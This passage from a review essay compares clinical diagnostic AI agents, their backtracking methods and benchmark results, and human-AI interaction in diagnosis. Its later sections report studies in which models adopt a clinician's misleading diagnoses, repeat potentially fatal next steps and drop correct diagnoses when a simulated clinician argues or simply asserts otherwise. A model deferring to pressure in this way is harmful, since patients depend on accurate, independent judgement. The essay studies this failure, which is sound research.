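Dai and colleagues built CDEG, a system that distinguishes evidence the agent lacks from evidence it has overlooked. They ran agents four times on each of 573 hospital cases and paired failed runs with similar successful runs on the same patient. To test which differences mattered, a model added a missing finding to the failed run, drew attention to an ignored one, or added a contrary finding to the successful run, then checked whether the preferred diagnosis changed. Findings that changed it went into a graph of possible revisions.

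Suppose the graph links pneumonia to embolism through four findings: breathlessness, pain on breathing in, a fast pulse and a recent operation. Mrs Brandt's record contains three of them, or 75%, which exceeds the system's threshold of 60%. CDEG then prompts the agent to ask about operations. If the record already includes her knee operation and the agent still proposes pneumonia, CDEG prompts it to reconsider the evidence. If the record contains a finding that favours pneumonia over embolism, CDEG leaves the diagnosis unchanged. One drawback of the threshold is that CDEG would not prompt the agent if the record contained only two of the four findings.

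Dai and colleagues tested the system on 200 other patients. The plain agent diagnosed 83 correctly and 117 incorrectly (counts converted from their percentages).

| Version | Wrong diagnoses corrected | Right diagnoses lost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reviews its own reasoning | 27 | 16 | 47.0% |
| Gather missing evidence only | 23 | 19 | 43.5% |
| Reconsider known evidence only | 35 | 23 | 47.5% |
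| Both, as in full CDEG | 39 | 16 | 53.0% |

Gathering more evidence, the remedy closest to ClinicalAgents' trigger, corrected 23 diagnoses but made 19 correct ones wrong. Reports that count only the corrected diagnoses can therefore be very misleading. Some diagnoses would change in each direction if the plain agent were run twice, so both counts overstate how many diagnoses each method itself corrected or spoiled.

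The contrary findings were supposed to keep the system from changing right diagnoses to wrong ones. Removing them lowered accuracy to 51.5%, but the system still lost 16 right diagnoses; the drop came from correcting three fewer wrong ones. Across four models, full CDEG lost 17.7% of the right diagnoses on these patients and 14.6% on a set of 107 exam-based cases, the lowest rates among the methods compared. The gains took only 1.3 to 1.4 extra turns per case.

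### A tree search that never goes back

*Beyond Uncertainty Reduction* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes CaRDI, a system that uses Monte Carlo tree search to decide at every turn whether to ask another question or commit to a diagnosis. CaRDI simulates the patient's possible answers, weighting each by how often patients with each disease give it and how likely each disease currently is. The simulated answers therefore don't depend entirely on the leading hypothesis, as they might if a language model improvised them.

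It also replaces confidence with clinical risk. In the paper's example, a question can make reflux look more certain without settling whether the patient might have acute coronary syndrome, a dangerous lack of blood flow to the heart. CaRDI estimates two kinds of loss, a wrong leading diagnosis and the omission of other plausible diseases, with severe diseases counting more. It then adds a safety margin based on how far earlier estimates fell short on separate cases. The value of a simulated line of questioning is

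value = −(cost of the questions) − (estimated risk at the end)

A question about Mrs Brandt's legs could have a high value even if it made the model less sure of pneumonia, because it would help keep embolism on the list of possible diagnoses. ClinicalAgents' reward gives no credit for such a loss of confidence.

On 490 patient records, planning by risk instead of uncertainty reduced the average clinical loss by 21.5%. The actual loss exceeded the estimate in 7% of cases with the safety margin and 37% without it. CaRDI asked roughly 3.6 questions per patient.

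CaRDI has no separate backtracking step and hardly needs one, because an unfavourable answer only lowers a disease's probability and a later answer can raise it again. However, the system needs a fixed list of diseases and questions, and reliable figures for how often each disease produces each answer. Zhou and colleagues took these from training records in the same collection as the test. The method also assumes that the answers are true and, once the disease is known, independent of each other. A false "no recent operations" would lower the probability of a clot, and the system has no rule for going back to check it.

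### When to stop

Letting the model decide when to stop may not work. In *CLIMB*, GPT-5.6 could end a consultation at any turn but asked all twenty permitted questions in 334 of 336 consultations. Many of these questions added little. Each of GPT-5.6's questions supplied 0.27 bits of information about a single disease, compared with 0.42 for a simple decision tree's, when both are measured over the number of questions the tree needed.

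A trigger that fires whenever the model can name a missing item encourages the same behaviour, so ClinicalAgents depends heavily on its four-step limit. That limit applies regardless of how close a case is to being solved. CaRDI's rule is better founded, since it stops when the expected fall in risk no longer justifies another question. *TrustMed-RL* (2026) also sets a budget but allows the agent to finish by handing the patient to a human. This would be sensible in the cervical cancer case, where ClinicalAgents still had ideas but had run out of evidence.

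### What cannot be undone at the bedside

In these evaluations, going back usually means looking something up in a finished case record. In *EvoClinician* (2026), for example, the examination agent returns the stored result of a requested test, or "NOT AVAILABLE" if the file has none. The patient doesn't get worse in the meantime, and no test affects a later one.

Mrs Brandt's condition can worsen while the system backtracks. Returning to the interview takes a minute, but a sputum culture takes a day or more, and another clot could reach her lungs before the result arrives. Ge and colleagues report an average running time of 369 seconds per case, which includes computing time but not the wait for test results.

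Some tests also do harm. In ClinicalAgents' successful case, the system orders a biopsy in the same round as a CT scan and a sputum culture. A doctor might wait for the scan and culture results before ordering the biopsy, because taking tissue from a lung can cause bleeding or collapse the lung. The reward has no term for this risk, so a question and a biopsy receive the same reward if each closes one gap and raises confidence equally.

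*MedTRACE* (2026), another diagnostic agent, does subtract a penalty for each tool when it chooses an action, and *EvoClinician* penalizes every turn and test. These penalties discourage unnecessary tests but don't capture whether an action can be reversed. For example, a tablet is cheap, but nobody can take it back once the patient has absorbed it.

Treatment also changes the evidence available when the system backtracks. Antibiotics can keep bacteria from growing in a later culture, and paracetamol can hide a fever. If Mrs Brandt has had both, a system that returns to the testing stage can't test her as she was before treatment. The record therefore needs to keep the old measurements and the time of each dose, even when the system discards the diagnosis that led to the treatment.

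Unlike a board-game program, a clinical system can take back a bad move only while it is planning, so the strictest checks belong just before an irreversible action. ClinicalAgents uses the same trigger for backtracking whatever action comes next. That trigger could help before Mrs Brandt is given antibiotics, because it might prompt the question about her knee. But once the scan has shown the clot, it could delay her anticoagulant because a sputum culture is still missing.

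## Do the complete loops beat simpler methods?

ClinicalAgents combines a shared record, a check for missing evidence and backtracking. Ge and colleagues tested whether this combination helps by comparing ClinicalAgents with nine simpler systems, all using GPT-5.2, on the same 2,023 MedChain cases. These were a random two thirds of the MedChain cases that include images.

ClinicalAgents averaged 0.511 over the six MedChain scores, compared with 0.452 for GPT-5.2 in a plain chain of prompts. The next best system, at 0.488, was MedChain-Agents, a team of agents from the benchmark's creators. A single agent following the ReAct pattern averaged 0.470, higher than the medical agent teams MDAgents (0.459) and MedAgents (0.455), so adding agents did not reliably help.

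### Where ClinicalAgents gains its points

Ge and colleagues also tested partial versions. One adds both memories to the plain chain. Another has the working memory, tree search and backtracking, but no library of guidelines and past cases.

| Score | Plain chain | Chain with both memories | Search and backtracking, no library | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department | 0.547 | 0.610 | 0.613 | 0.624 |
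| Sub-department | 0.305 | 0.319 | 0.339 | 0.354 |
| Test ordering | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.465 | 0.482 |
| Imaging report | 0.428 | 0.446 | 0.467 | 0.480 |
| Diagnosis | 0.575 | 0.581 | 0.591 | 0.598 |
| Treatment | 0.472 | 0.486 | 0.502 | 0.526 |
| Average | 0.452 | 0.476 | 0.496 | 0.511 |

Diagnosis improved least, accounting for about 6% of the total gain, compared with 27% for test ordering and 36% for the two referral scores. The average diagnosis score rose by about 0.1 points on the original 1-to-5 scale.

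The referral gain can't come from stopping earlier errors, because referral is the first stage. ClinicalAgents may make a better first choice. It may also change the department after seeing test results, which a plain chain can't do. In that case the comparison favours the loop, because referral in MedChain is meant to be based on the chief complaint alone.

The check for missing evidence raised the test-ordering score by a quarter, as expected. But diagnosis improved by only 4%, less than it should have if badly chosen tests were the main cause of wrong diagnoses. MedChain may understate the benefit, because its test categories are broad and the images come from the case file anyway. Or most of the corrected orders may not have affected the diagnosis.

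The partial versions don't isolate the effect of backtracking, because search and backtracking were added together. Adding them to a chain that already has both memories raises the average by 0.035 and the diagnosis score by less than 0.02. A version that searched but could never return to an earlier stage would have separated their effects.

The results with other models vary more. The diagnosis score rose by 0.011 with Qwen3-VL, 0.030 with the small medical model HuaTuoGPT-o1 and 0.046 with DeepSeek-R1. HuaTuoGPT-o1 gained the most on average, and its test-ordering score doubled from 0.15 to 0.30.

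Ge and colleagues also tested ClinicalAgents on four sets of single medical questions, where it rarely backtracked. It averaged 0.805, compared with 0.760 for GPT-5.2 alone and 0.785 for GPT-5.2 with solved examples and step-by-step prompting. The improvements were not statistically significant. Still, the 0.045 difference from GPT-5.2 alone, with hardly any backtracking, suggests that prompts and memories may also explain a good part of the 0.059 difference on MedChain.

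### The matched-compute comparison

A loop usually calls the model more often than a plain chain, so it might do better only because of the extra calls. To test this, Ge and colleagues ran the plain chain three, five and seven times on each case and took a majority vote.

| System | Average score | Tokens per case | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, three runs | 0.457 | 45,265 | $0.12 |
| Chain, five runs | 0.458 | 76,058 | $0.21 |
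| Chain, seven runs | 0.458 | 104,733 | $0.30 |
| MedAgents | 0.455 | 44,599 | $0.13 |
| MedChain-Agents | 0.488 | 30,892 | $0.09 |
| ClinicalAgents | 0.511 | 23,438 | $0.07 |

Repeated runs barely helped, and ClinicalAgents did better than seven runs while using less than a quarter of the tokens. This is good evidence that the amount of computation alone does not explain its lead.

But majority voting is a weak baseline. It suits multiple-choice answers better than written reports and free-text diagnoses, and a model tends to repeat its own mistakes. More importantly, running a fixed chain seven times doesn't make it go back and ask for what the first run missed. If the first run fails to ask Mrs Brandt about operations, the other six may too.

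One run of the chain takes about 15,000 tokens, and the full loop uses only about 8,000 more. A fairer baseline would use those 8,000 tokens to prompt the model once more to identify missing information, then run one more round of questions and tests. If this baseline came close to 0.511, the tree search would be unnecessary.

### A higher score with more persistent errors

Ge and colleagues attribute the higher average partly to reduced error accumulation. The final scores can't establish this, because a system can score higher while its errors persist longer.

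A system that never corrects its mistakes can still be more accurate than one that does, if it makes fewer of them. For example, two five-stage systems might both start from a correct reading of the case. The first has a slip rate of 10% and a recovery rate of 20% at each stage, and ends up right 72% of the time. The second has a slip rate of 5% and never recovers, and ends up right 0.95^5, or 77%, of the time.

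ClinicalAgents could have improved in the same way. A better prompt for choosing tests reduces new errors at that stage whether or not the system can repair anything later. To show that the loop reduces error accumulation, researchers would need to count how often correct work became wrong and wrong work became correct at every stage, with the loop on and with it off. MedChain has a reference answer for every stage, so this is possible, though the graded scores would need a cut-off for correctness.

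Ge and colleagues give no such counts, and they report their figures for backtracking (83% and 64%) only with the loop on.

A second test would not need cut-offs. Researchers could run both the own-output and expert-context evaluations with the loop on and with it off. If the loop keeps errors from spreading, the gap between the two evaluations should be smaller with it on. Hints in the clinicians' notes would help whether the loop is on or off, so this bias would partly cancel out.

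### A panel with a built-in opponent

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, handles revision differently. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a panel of five doctors, all played by one language model.

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps the three most likely diseases, with probabilities, and updates them after every finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests per round that best separate those diseases.
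- Dr. Challenger looks for anchoring, points out contrary evidence and proposes tests that could refute the leading diagnosis.
- Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests and vetoes expensive ones that would add little.
- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and that the panel's reasoning is consistent.

After a debate, the panel asks questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis. It reconsiders its list every round, so it has no separate backtracking step. However, it can't withdraw a final diagnosis.

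In Mrs Brandt's case, the Challenger's role would call for explanations other than pneumonia for her pain and fast pulse. Stewardship might then suggest a D-dimer blood test instead of a CT scan. That would be poor advice sixteen days after an operation, because surgery itself raises D-dimer. The Checklist would not flag the problem, because a D-dimer is a valid test and the plan is consistent.

Nori and colleagues tested the panel on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The player sees two or three sentences and has to request everything else from a gatekeeper, a language model that holds the full case file. If the file lacks a requested result, the gatekeeper invents one that fits the case. In early trials it answered "Not Available" instead, and players could infer from this that they were on the wrong track. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies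 and flagged eight, none of which gave away the diagnosis.

Another model, o3, grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 or 5 counts as correct, meaning the patient's care would be largely the same as with the true diagnosis. In-house physicians disagreed with o3 on five of 112 diagnoses.

The benchmark also adds up the cost of the tests at US prices, plus $300 per visit. A visit can include any number of questions but ends when the player orders a test, so asking Mrs Brandt about operations after her X-ray would apparently cost another $300. This discourages the cheapest and safest kind of backtracking.

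### What the panel adds to the model

Microsoft published a peer-reviewed version that used newer models in *Science* on 22 October 2026. DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese-language account of that version, gives the results for GPT-5.

| Version | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| o3 alone (2025) | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 panel | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| o3 panel with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
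| Several o3 panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |
| GPT-5 alone (2026) | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| GPT-5 panel | 83.2% | $5,430 |
| Panel with a budget (2026) | 80.9% | $2,241 |

The panel raised o3's score by 3.3 percentage points, or about ten cases, a gain that Nori and colleagues did not find statistically significant. It raised GPT-5's score by 4.3 points, or about 13 cases. In the 2025 version, the average gain across models was 11 points, and weaker models gained the most.

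The choice of model mattered far more than the panel. GPT-4o alone solved 49.3% of the cases and o3 alone solved 78.6%, a difference about nine times as large as the gain from adding the panel to o3. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report on the *Science* version, likewise attributes much of the improvement in diagnosis to stronger underlying models.

The savings are larger and more consistent than the gains in accuracy. The panel cut the cost of diagnosis by 40% with o3 and 35% with GPT-5. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, o3 ordered a brain scan and an EEG for suspected antibiotic poisoning and reached a wrong diagnosis, at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons available in the hospital, asked the patient about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests, and confirmed the correct diagnosis for $795.

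Part of this saving may come from the instructions. In the 2025 study, the single model was instructed to ask enough questions and order enough tests to reach a diagnosis, but its prompt didn't mention cost. The panel had a member whose job was to save money. A single model told to avoid expensive tests would be a better control, as would one told to look for evidence against its own diagnosis.

Nori and colleagues read a variety of cases in which the panel and o3 disagreed. They report that the panel often sought contrary evidence and changed course, while o3 seemed to stick to its first impression. This is the closest the study comes to evidence about error accumulation. However, they chose the cases by hand. Their five versions of the panel differ in budget, permitted actions and number of panels, but all include the Challenger, so its contribution is unknown.

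Combining several panels raised accuracy with o3 to 85.5%, significantly higher than a single run of o3. Nori and colleagues don't compare this result with several runs of o3 combined in the same way. They consider the cost of running the model, about $0.15 per case, negligible compared with the cost of medical tests. That is reasonable for a hospital, but showing that the panel structure caused the improvement would still require a comparison with matched compute.

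### How the doctors worked

The 21 doctors in the 2025 study worked under unusual restrictions. They typed questions to the gatekeeper and could not use search engines, language models or other online medical sources, partly because the original cases are online. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They took about 12 minutes per case, at an average cost of $2,963, and got 19.9% right. They saw only the 56 most recent cases, whereas the main figures for the models cover all 304.

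The October 2026 version relaxed one of these restrictions by also testing doctors with reference material. According to DoNews, they got about 22% of cases right without it and about 36% with it. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) accordingly reports that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians, down from four times in the 2025 version. The new version still did not include specialists, who would normally handle such cases.

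Whether the panel is cheaper than doctors also depends on the version. Doctors who could look things up spent $4,725 per case, less than the GPT-5 panel without a budget. Only the version with a budget was cheaper, spending less than half as much as the doctors.

The new version also added 325 emergency department cases, of which the panel got about 80% right and doctors about 47%. This partly addresses a weakness of the earlier study, which used only rare and difficult cases. But news reports compare the panel with doctors on these cases rather than with GPT-5 alone, so the result is weak evidence of how much the five roles help.

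### Gains from answers that were missing

A structured procedure can raise scores by getting a model to finish its answer. In *Output Discipline Sets the Floor*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured how much of their own system's gain came from this, using 200 cases from traditional Chinese medicine. Practitioners assign patients to "syndromes", which are named patterns of signs such as tongue colour and pulse. The comparison doesn't depend on whether those syndromes are medically valid.

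Their protocol makes the model compare every candidate syndrome with every finding and mark the finding as supporting, opposing or irrelevant. If the model has not rejected at least half of the candidates, it must re-examine the evidence before concluding. It then writes its conclusion on one line in a fixed format. The score is again intersection over union.

| Model | Alone | With the protocol |
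|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.289 | 0.556 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.496 | 0.576 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.551 | 0.464 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.481 | 0.365 |

DeepSeek's score nearly doubled with the protocol, but without it, the model gave a usable answer in only 38.5% of cases in the first run. On the 43 cases it answered in every run without the protocol, the protocol lowered its score from 0.866 to 0.781. The whole gain came from the other 157 cases, which the model had failed to answer at least once without the protocol. Its score on those rose from 0.132 to 0.494.

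The protocol's token limit was also four times as high, which could have helped the model finish. Liu and colleagues used running times to identify cases in which the protocol typically finished within the smaller limit. Among those that had lacked answers, the gain was still 0.37, so the extra tokens were probably not the main cause.

The format explains only part of DeepSeek's improvement. With only the list of candidates and the one-line format, its score rose to 0.413, which was a little under half of the gain from the full protocol. On a second task, identifying the underlying disease process, the format alone made no real difference (0.212 before, 0.204 after), while the full protocol reached 0.482. The prescribed reasoning steps and the background material apparently also helped DeepSeek reach a conclusion.

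The verification step, which compares candidates with findings, showed no benefit on Qwen3-4B, the only model on which the researchers isolated it. Adding the step to an otherwise complete protocol lowered the model's score by 0.027, a difference that could be due to chance. Removing all the medical background material left the score unchanged.

The protocol's benefit for Kimi K3 was to almost eliminate the variation between runs, whose average scores otherwise ranged from 0.245 to 0.636. But a majority vote over three ordinary runs scored 0.631, higher than the protocol's 0.576. Liu and colleagues accept that voting is better when only the score matters, and recommend their protocol because it records why the model rejected each candidate.

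This test measured checking more than backtracking. The benchmark supplied the candidates and the complete case, so the system did not need to ask questions, and its feedback between turns did not run.

The same researchers found a clearer benefit when they planted errors in mathematics problems. They gave DeepSeek 243 word problems with mostly altered premises. On problems it could otherwise solve, its accuracy fell from 98.6% to 94.7%. Telling the model to correct false premises raised this to about 96%, and a version of the protocol that began by checking each premise raised it to 99.6%. The check found 89.8% of the altered premises and wrongly flagged 6.8% of the correct ones. So a separate check can stop an inherited error when the problem contains enough information to reveal it.

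Missing answers could also affect the comparisons for ClinicalAgents and MAI-DxO. HuaTuoGPT-o1's test-ordering score may have doubled partly because this small model had not kept to the permitted list of tests. GPT-5.2 is less likely to have this problem. Reporting the share of unusable answers with and without the loop would take little work and would show whether they affected the scores.

### Do the gains hold on other tasks?

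*MedAgentBoard* (2025) compares teams of agents with single models and with conventional methods, such as programs trained for one task. It covers medical questions with and without images, plain-language summaries, predictions from health records, and clinical workflows. Teams completed more of the work in some workflow tasks, but they did not consistently beat a strong single model on text questions. Conventional methods generally did better on image questions and predictions from records. The audit of six medical teams described earlier also found that those teams lost to a single model more often than they won.

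These results can be reconciled with those of ClinicalAgents and MAI-DxO. When a question already contains all the facts, a team can do little except discuss them. ClinicalAgents gained most on referral and test ordering, and MAI-DxO's most reliable benefit was cheaper testing. The loops therefore seem most useful when the system has to decide what to find out next, which is also when a wrong hypothesis can do the most damage.

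*MEDDxAgent* (2025) gives some support to this view. Its orchestrator directs a simulated patient interview, a search for medical knowledge and a diagnosis agent, and revises a ranked list of diseases over several rounds. On respiratory, skin and rare diseases, repeated revision improved accuracy by more than 10% when the patient's details were incomplete at the start. But later rounds can also add new answers from the patient, which should improve the list even if the system is bad at revising its own conclusions. Revising the list several times without new information would show how much revision contributes by itself.

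### Accuracy, cost and harm

None of these comparisons measured harm to patients. Ge and colleagues measured agreement with reference answers, and their treatment score can't distinguish Mrs Brandt's antibiotics from the anticoagulant she needs. *MedAgentBoard* and *MEDDxAgent* measured task performance.

Liu and colleagues added safety rules for prescriptions, such as blocking herbs that are dangerous in pregnancy. They checked these rules and other parts of the software with 21 automated tests, which included a prescription for 50 grams of ephedra. The main benchmark ended before any prescription, so it could not measure whether the rules made treatment safer.

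Nori and colleagues measured both accuracy and cost, and treat cost as a rough substitute for other burdens, such as a test's invasiveness. But a test's price does not reliably indicate how dangerous it is. Their cases also included no healthy patients or patients with harmless conditions, so they could not measure how often the system diagnoses a disease that isn't there. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation in the *Science* version did not establish patient outcomes.

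The 2025 grading scale could provide a first estimate of harm. A grade of 1 means that acting on the diagnosis would probably lead to harmful care, and a grade of 3 means that the general type of disease is right but an important detail is wrong. The published accuracy counts both as incorrect. If the panel turned ten grade 3 answers into correct ones and five others into grade 1 answers, its accuracy would rise by 3.3 points, the same gain as with o3, but five more patients would be at risk of harmful care.

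## What happens when a clinician is part of the loop

In most proposed uses, a doctor reviews the model's answer before it affects the patient's care. The doctor is therefore another stage of the process, with their own rates of making and correcting mistakes. They can correct the model's mistake, pass it on or add a new one. A doctor's mistake can also affect the model's answer, because doctors often tell the model what they suspect.

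A clinician's errors and a chatbot's errors add up rather than cancel out, according to a paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine* described by Seugling (2026) in *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up*, a newsletter for clinicians. The paper is probably W. Michael Brode's review in that journal. Bihorac (2026) reports in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* that Brode recommends doctors form their own assessment before consulting an AI, and that he asks developers to design their software to allow this.

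A doctor and a model could make the same mistake more often if the model reads the doctor's diagnosis first. Suppose each gets 20% of cases wrong, and their mistakes are independent. Both are wrong in 4% of cases. When only one is wrong, they disagree, which gives the doctor a reason to look again. Now suppose the model reads the doctor's diagnosis first and, if it is wrong, adopts it half the time and otherwise still errs 20% of the time. Both are then wrong in 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 12%, of cases. In most of those cases the model agrees with the doctor, so the mistake looks confirmed.

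### When the model has read the doctor's opinion

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured how much a model's answer depends on the doctor's. They used 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and tested eight models at various reasoning settings, for 21 configurations in total. Each configuration answered three versions of every case, 20 times per version. The first version contained only the case. The second added an expert's list of possible diagnoses, which included the correct one, and sensible next steps. The third was misleading: it removed the correct diagnosis from the expert's list and replaced the next steps with ones that an inexperienced doctor might suggest. The prompt told the models to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

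The expert's input made all 21 models more likely to include the correct diagnosis, by 20.4 percentage points on average. The misleading input made 14 of them significantly less likely to include it and lowered the average across all 21 by 5.4 points. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points without reasoning but 1.7 to 4.4 at its higher reasoning settings.

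As in expert-context evaluations, the 20.4-point gain does not measure better reasoning, because the expert's list contained the answer. Lopez and colleagues say they can't separate reasoning from echoing, but their figures suggest that echoing explains a good deal of the gain. When the non-reasoning version of Qwen3 saw the expert's list, the share of the expert's diagnoses it included rose by 48.5 points, and its rate of including the correct diagnosis rose by 44.2 points. If it had recognised the correct disease on its merits, it would probably have adopted that disease more readily than the others. This comparison is rough because the two rates started from different levels. All 21 models also ranked the correct diagnosis first more often, which suggests some weighing of the evidence, although a model has to list a diagnosis before it can rank it first.

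Real doctors' input had a similar effect. When GPT-4o received diagnoses that practising clinicians had written for six other cases, the share of its answers that included at least three of the clinician's diagnoses rose from 8.3% to 79.4%.

A patient who insists on a wrong diagnosis can also mislead a model, but the doctors in the misleading version didn't have to insist on one. If Mrs Brandt's doctor types "pneumonia, bronchitis or heart failure", each suggestion is reasonable, but the list is misleading because it leaves out the clot.

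The models also repeated dangerous advice. Clinicians graded how much harm each misleading next step could do. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal steps in at least one of its 20 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro at its high setting repeated 11%. Keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs reduced the average for potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3%, but also removed about a fifth of the helpful steps. This comparison overstates the filter's benefit, because the 32.1% includes steps that appeared in only one of 20 runs, and a doctor who asks once would see fewer of them.

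A much simpler remedy was to add a sentence to the doctor's input saying that the doctor was not confident in the reasoning. This recovered most or all of the lost accuracy with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and kept the benefit of expert input. But GPT-5 still repeated many of the most harmful steps. Zeng and Zhang got a worse result from a similar warning about a model's own earlier estimate, perhaps because they used a much smaller model.

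### Arguing with the model

Lopez and colleagues then had a simulated clinician argue with the models, giving reasons for either the correct diagnosis when a model was wrong or a plausible wrong one when it was right.

| Model | Wrong diagnoses corrected | Correct diagnoses abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26% to 28% | 6% to 7% |
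| Qwen3 with reasoning | 12% | 7% |

GPT-4o ends up with the clinician's diagnosis almost regardless of its own initial diagnosis, so it is useless for settling a disagreement. GPT-5 with reasoning seldom abandons a correct diagnosis, but it keeps nearly three quarters of its wrong ones. A doctor who has just found Mrs Brandt's swollen calf might therefore fail to change its diagnosis from pneumonia to a clot. These figures cover only cases in which the model had already listed the correct diagnosis, so it could be harder to correct a model that had not listed a clot at all.

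Giving reasons for a wrong diagnosis did not always make it more persuasive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned 43% of its correct diagnoses when the clinician gave reasons for a wrong one and 74% when the clinician asserted it without reasons. Lopez and colleagues suggest that the model examines an explicit argument more critically but treats a bare assertion as authoritative.

### When the doctor has read the model's answer

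*The 5R's of large language model‐assisted diagnosis* (Barish, Auerbach and Ranji, 2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to prefer a machine's advice to human judgement. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, describes a related problem called automation complacency, which is monitoring an automated system poorly, especially when it is very reliable. A better model makes fewer errors, but doctors may then catch a smaller share of those that remain.

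Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested automation bias in 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its answers. The physicians worked through six written cases and could consult GPT-4o. Half could see accurate suggestions throughout, but for the other half, the researchers planted errors in three suggestions. In one case, a woman had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing, weakness that worsened during the day, and antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis. The planted suggestion was ALS, a fatal nerve disease, and cited an electrical muscle test that was not in the case.

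Bihorac gives average diagnostic reasoning scores of 73.3% for the physicians offered flawed suggestions and 84.9% for the others. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, gives 76% and 90%, presumably on another measure. If Bihorac's scores average all six cases and the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, scores on those three were about 23 points lower. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted the chatbot, so the drop was probably larger among those who read a wrong suggestion.

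The trial shows that trained physicians remain vulnerable. Ashoo also takes it as evidence that training makes no difference, but it can't show that because every participant had taken the course.

In another experiment that Ashoo describes, junior clinicians noticed 15.8% of the false statements in medical information written by GPT-4o, and 13% of the clinicians noticed none. The detection rate was no better when the stakes were higher. In the formula for the net gain from a check, s would be about 0.16 for such a reviewer. The encounters were simulated, and experienced doctors might do better.

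Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. NEJM Clinician reports that in a 2024 trial with 50 physicians and six cases, access to GPT-4 did not improve the physicians' diagnoses, even though GPT-4 did better by itself. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions a later trial that gave doctors the information in sequence and found a modest improvement.

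The 2026 ALLIANCE trial tested Prof. Valmed, a certified diagnostic support system, on difficult rheumatology cases. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) summarises the results for 82 physicians at seven hospitals in two countries. Physicians with the software ranked the correct diagnosis first in 22.2% of cases before using it and 33.3% afterwards. Those with conventional search tools improved from 23.3% to 35.0%. The software was faster, however, averaging 94 seconds per case compared with 206.

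The two groups were almost equally accurate, so the trial provides no evidence that the software caused additional mistakes. However, the researchers did report overconfidence and over-reliance, and Yesil Science warns that such tools could speed up confident mistakes. The value of the time saved depends on how doctors use it; two minutes would be enough to look at Mrs Brandt's legs, for example.

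### What helps doctors catch the model's mistakes

The best-known experiment on whether explanations protect clinicians from AI errors had discouraging results. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) showed 457 US clinicians cases of acute respiratory failure. Systematically biased AI predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from their unaided baseline. Bihorac reports that showing them which areas of the chest X-ray the model had used recovered little of this loss.

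Unlike a marked area on an X-ray, a written chain of reasoning may contain a claim that the doctor can check. The ALS suggestion in Qazi's trial is an example, since anyone who looked for the muscle test would have found it missing. But written reasoning can also make a wrong answer more persuasive, so we can't tell from Jabbour's result whether a pipeline should show its intermediate steps.

Brode's advice to think before consulting the AI has mixed support. Researchers at Stanford and Microsoft tested both orders with 70 US physicians working through written cases. Reasoning scores averaged 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when the physician did, but the difference was not statistically significant. The order affected the AI's answers much more. In an exploratory analysis of 58 exchanges, the AI's answer included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when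 it had seen them and in 3% when it went first.

In another experiment, 48 physicians listened to recorded heart sounds while an AI became gradually less reliable. Recording their own judgement first did not improve their overall accuracy. It may still be good practice, because a doctor who hasn't formed a view is unlikely to notice a disagreement. The doctor and the model would be most independent if each recorded an opinion before seeing the other's. Bihorac recommends that hospitals ask vendors to demonstrate this arrangement, but none of these experiments shows that it makes patients safer.

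There is less evidence on whether showing doctors dissent helps. A multi-agent system could show the doctor a minority opinion instead of a possibly false consensus. Mrs Brandt's doctor, for example, would read "two agents suspect pneumonia, one suspects a clot". Similarly, when a single model agrees with the doctor entirely, Barish and colleagues recommend asking it to argue against the leading diagnosis. They present this as practical advice and report no trial of it. None of the experiments above tested whether doctors who see dissent catch more errors, or how often a mistaken objection leads them to abandon a correct diagnosis.

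An AI that asks medical students questions may teach them to diagnose better than one that gives them answers. In a trial with Chinese medical students, one AI asked them to explain their reasoning and another gave answers on request. A week after the researchers withdrew both AIs, 24.6% of the students who had started with questions alone solved a difficult case, compared with 14.4% of those who could get answers from the start and 9% of those who had worked without AI. The result comes from one case, and the analysis left out 107 of the 496 students. Still, it matters for verification because a doctor who has not learned to diagnose without help is unlikely to check a model well.

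US law also relies on the doctor's ability to check. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some decision-support software for clinicians does not count as a medical device if, among other conditions, they can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software. In January 2026 the Food and Drug Administration relaxed its guidance for software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, but the review condition remains. The exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, so it would not cover a pipeline that reads Mrs Brandt's X-ray. The review condition concerns what doctors are able to review, and the physicians in Qazi's trial were also able to review the cases.

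### Software that checks the doctor

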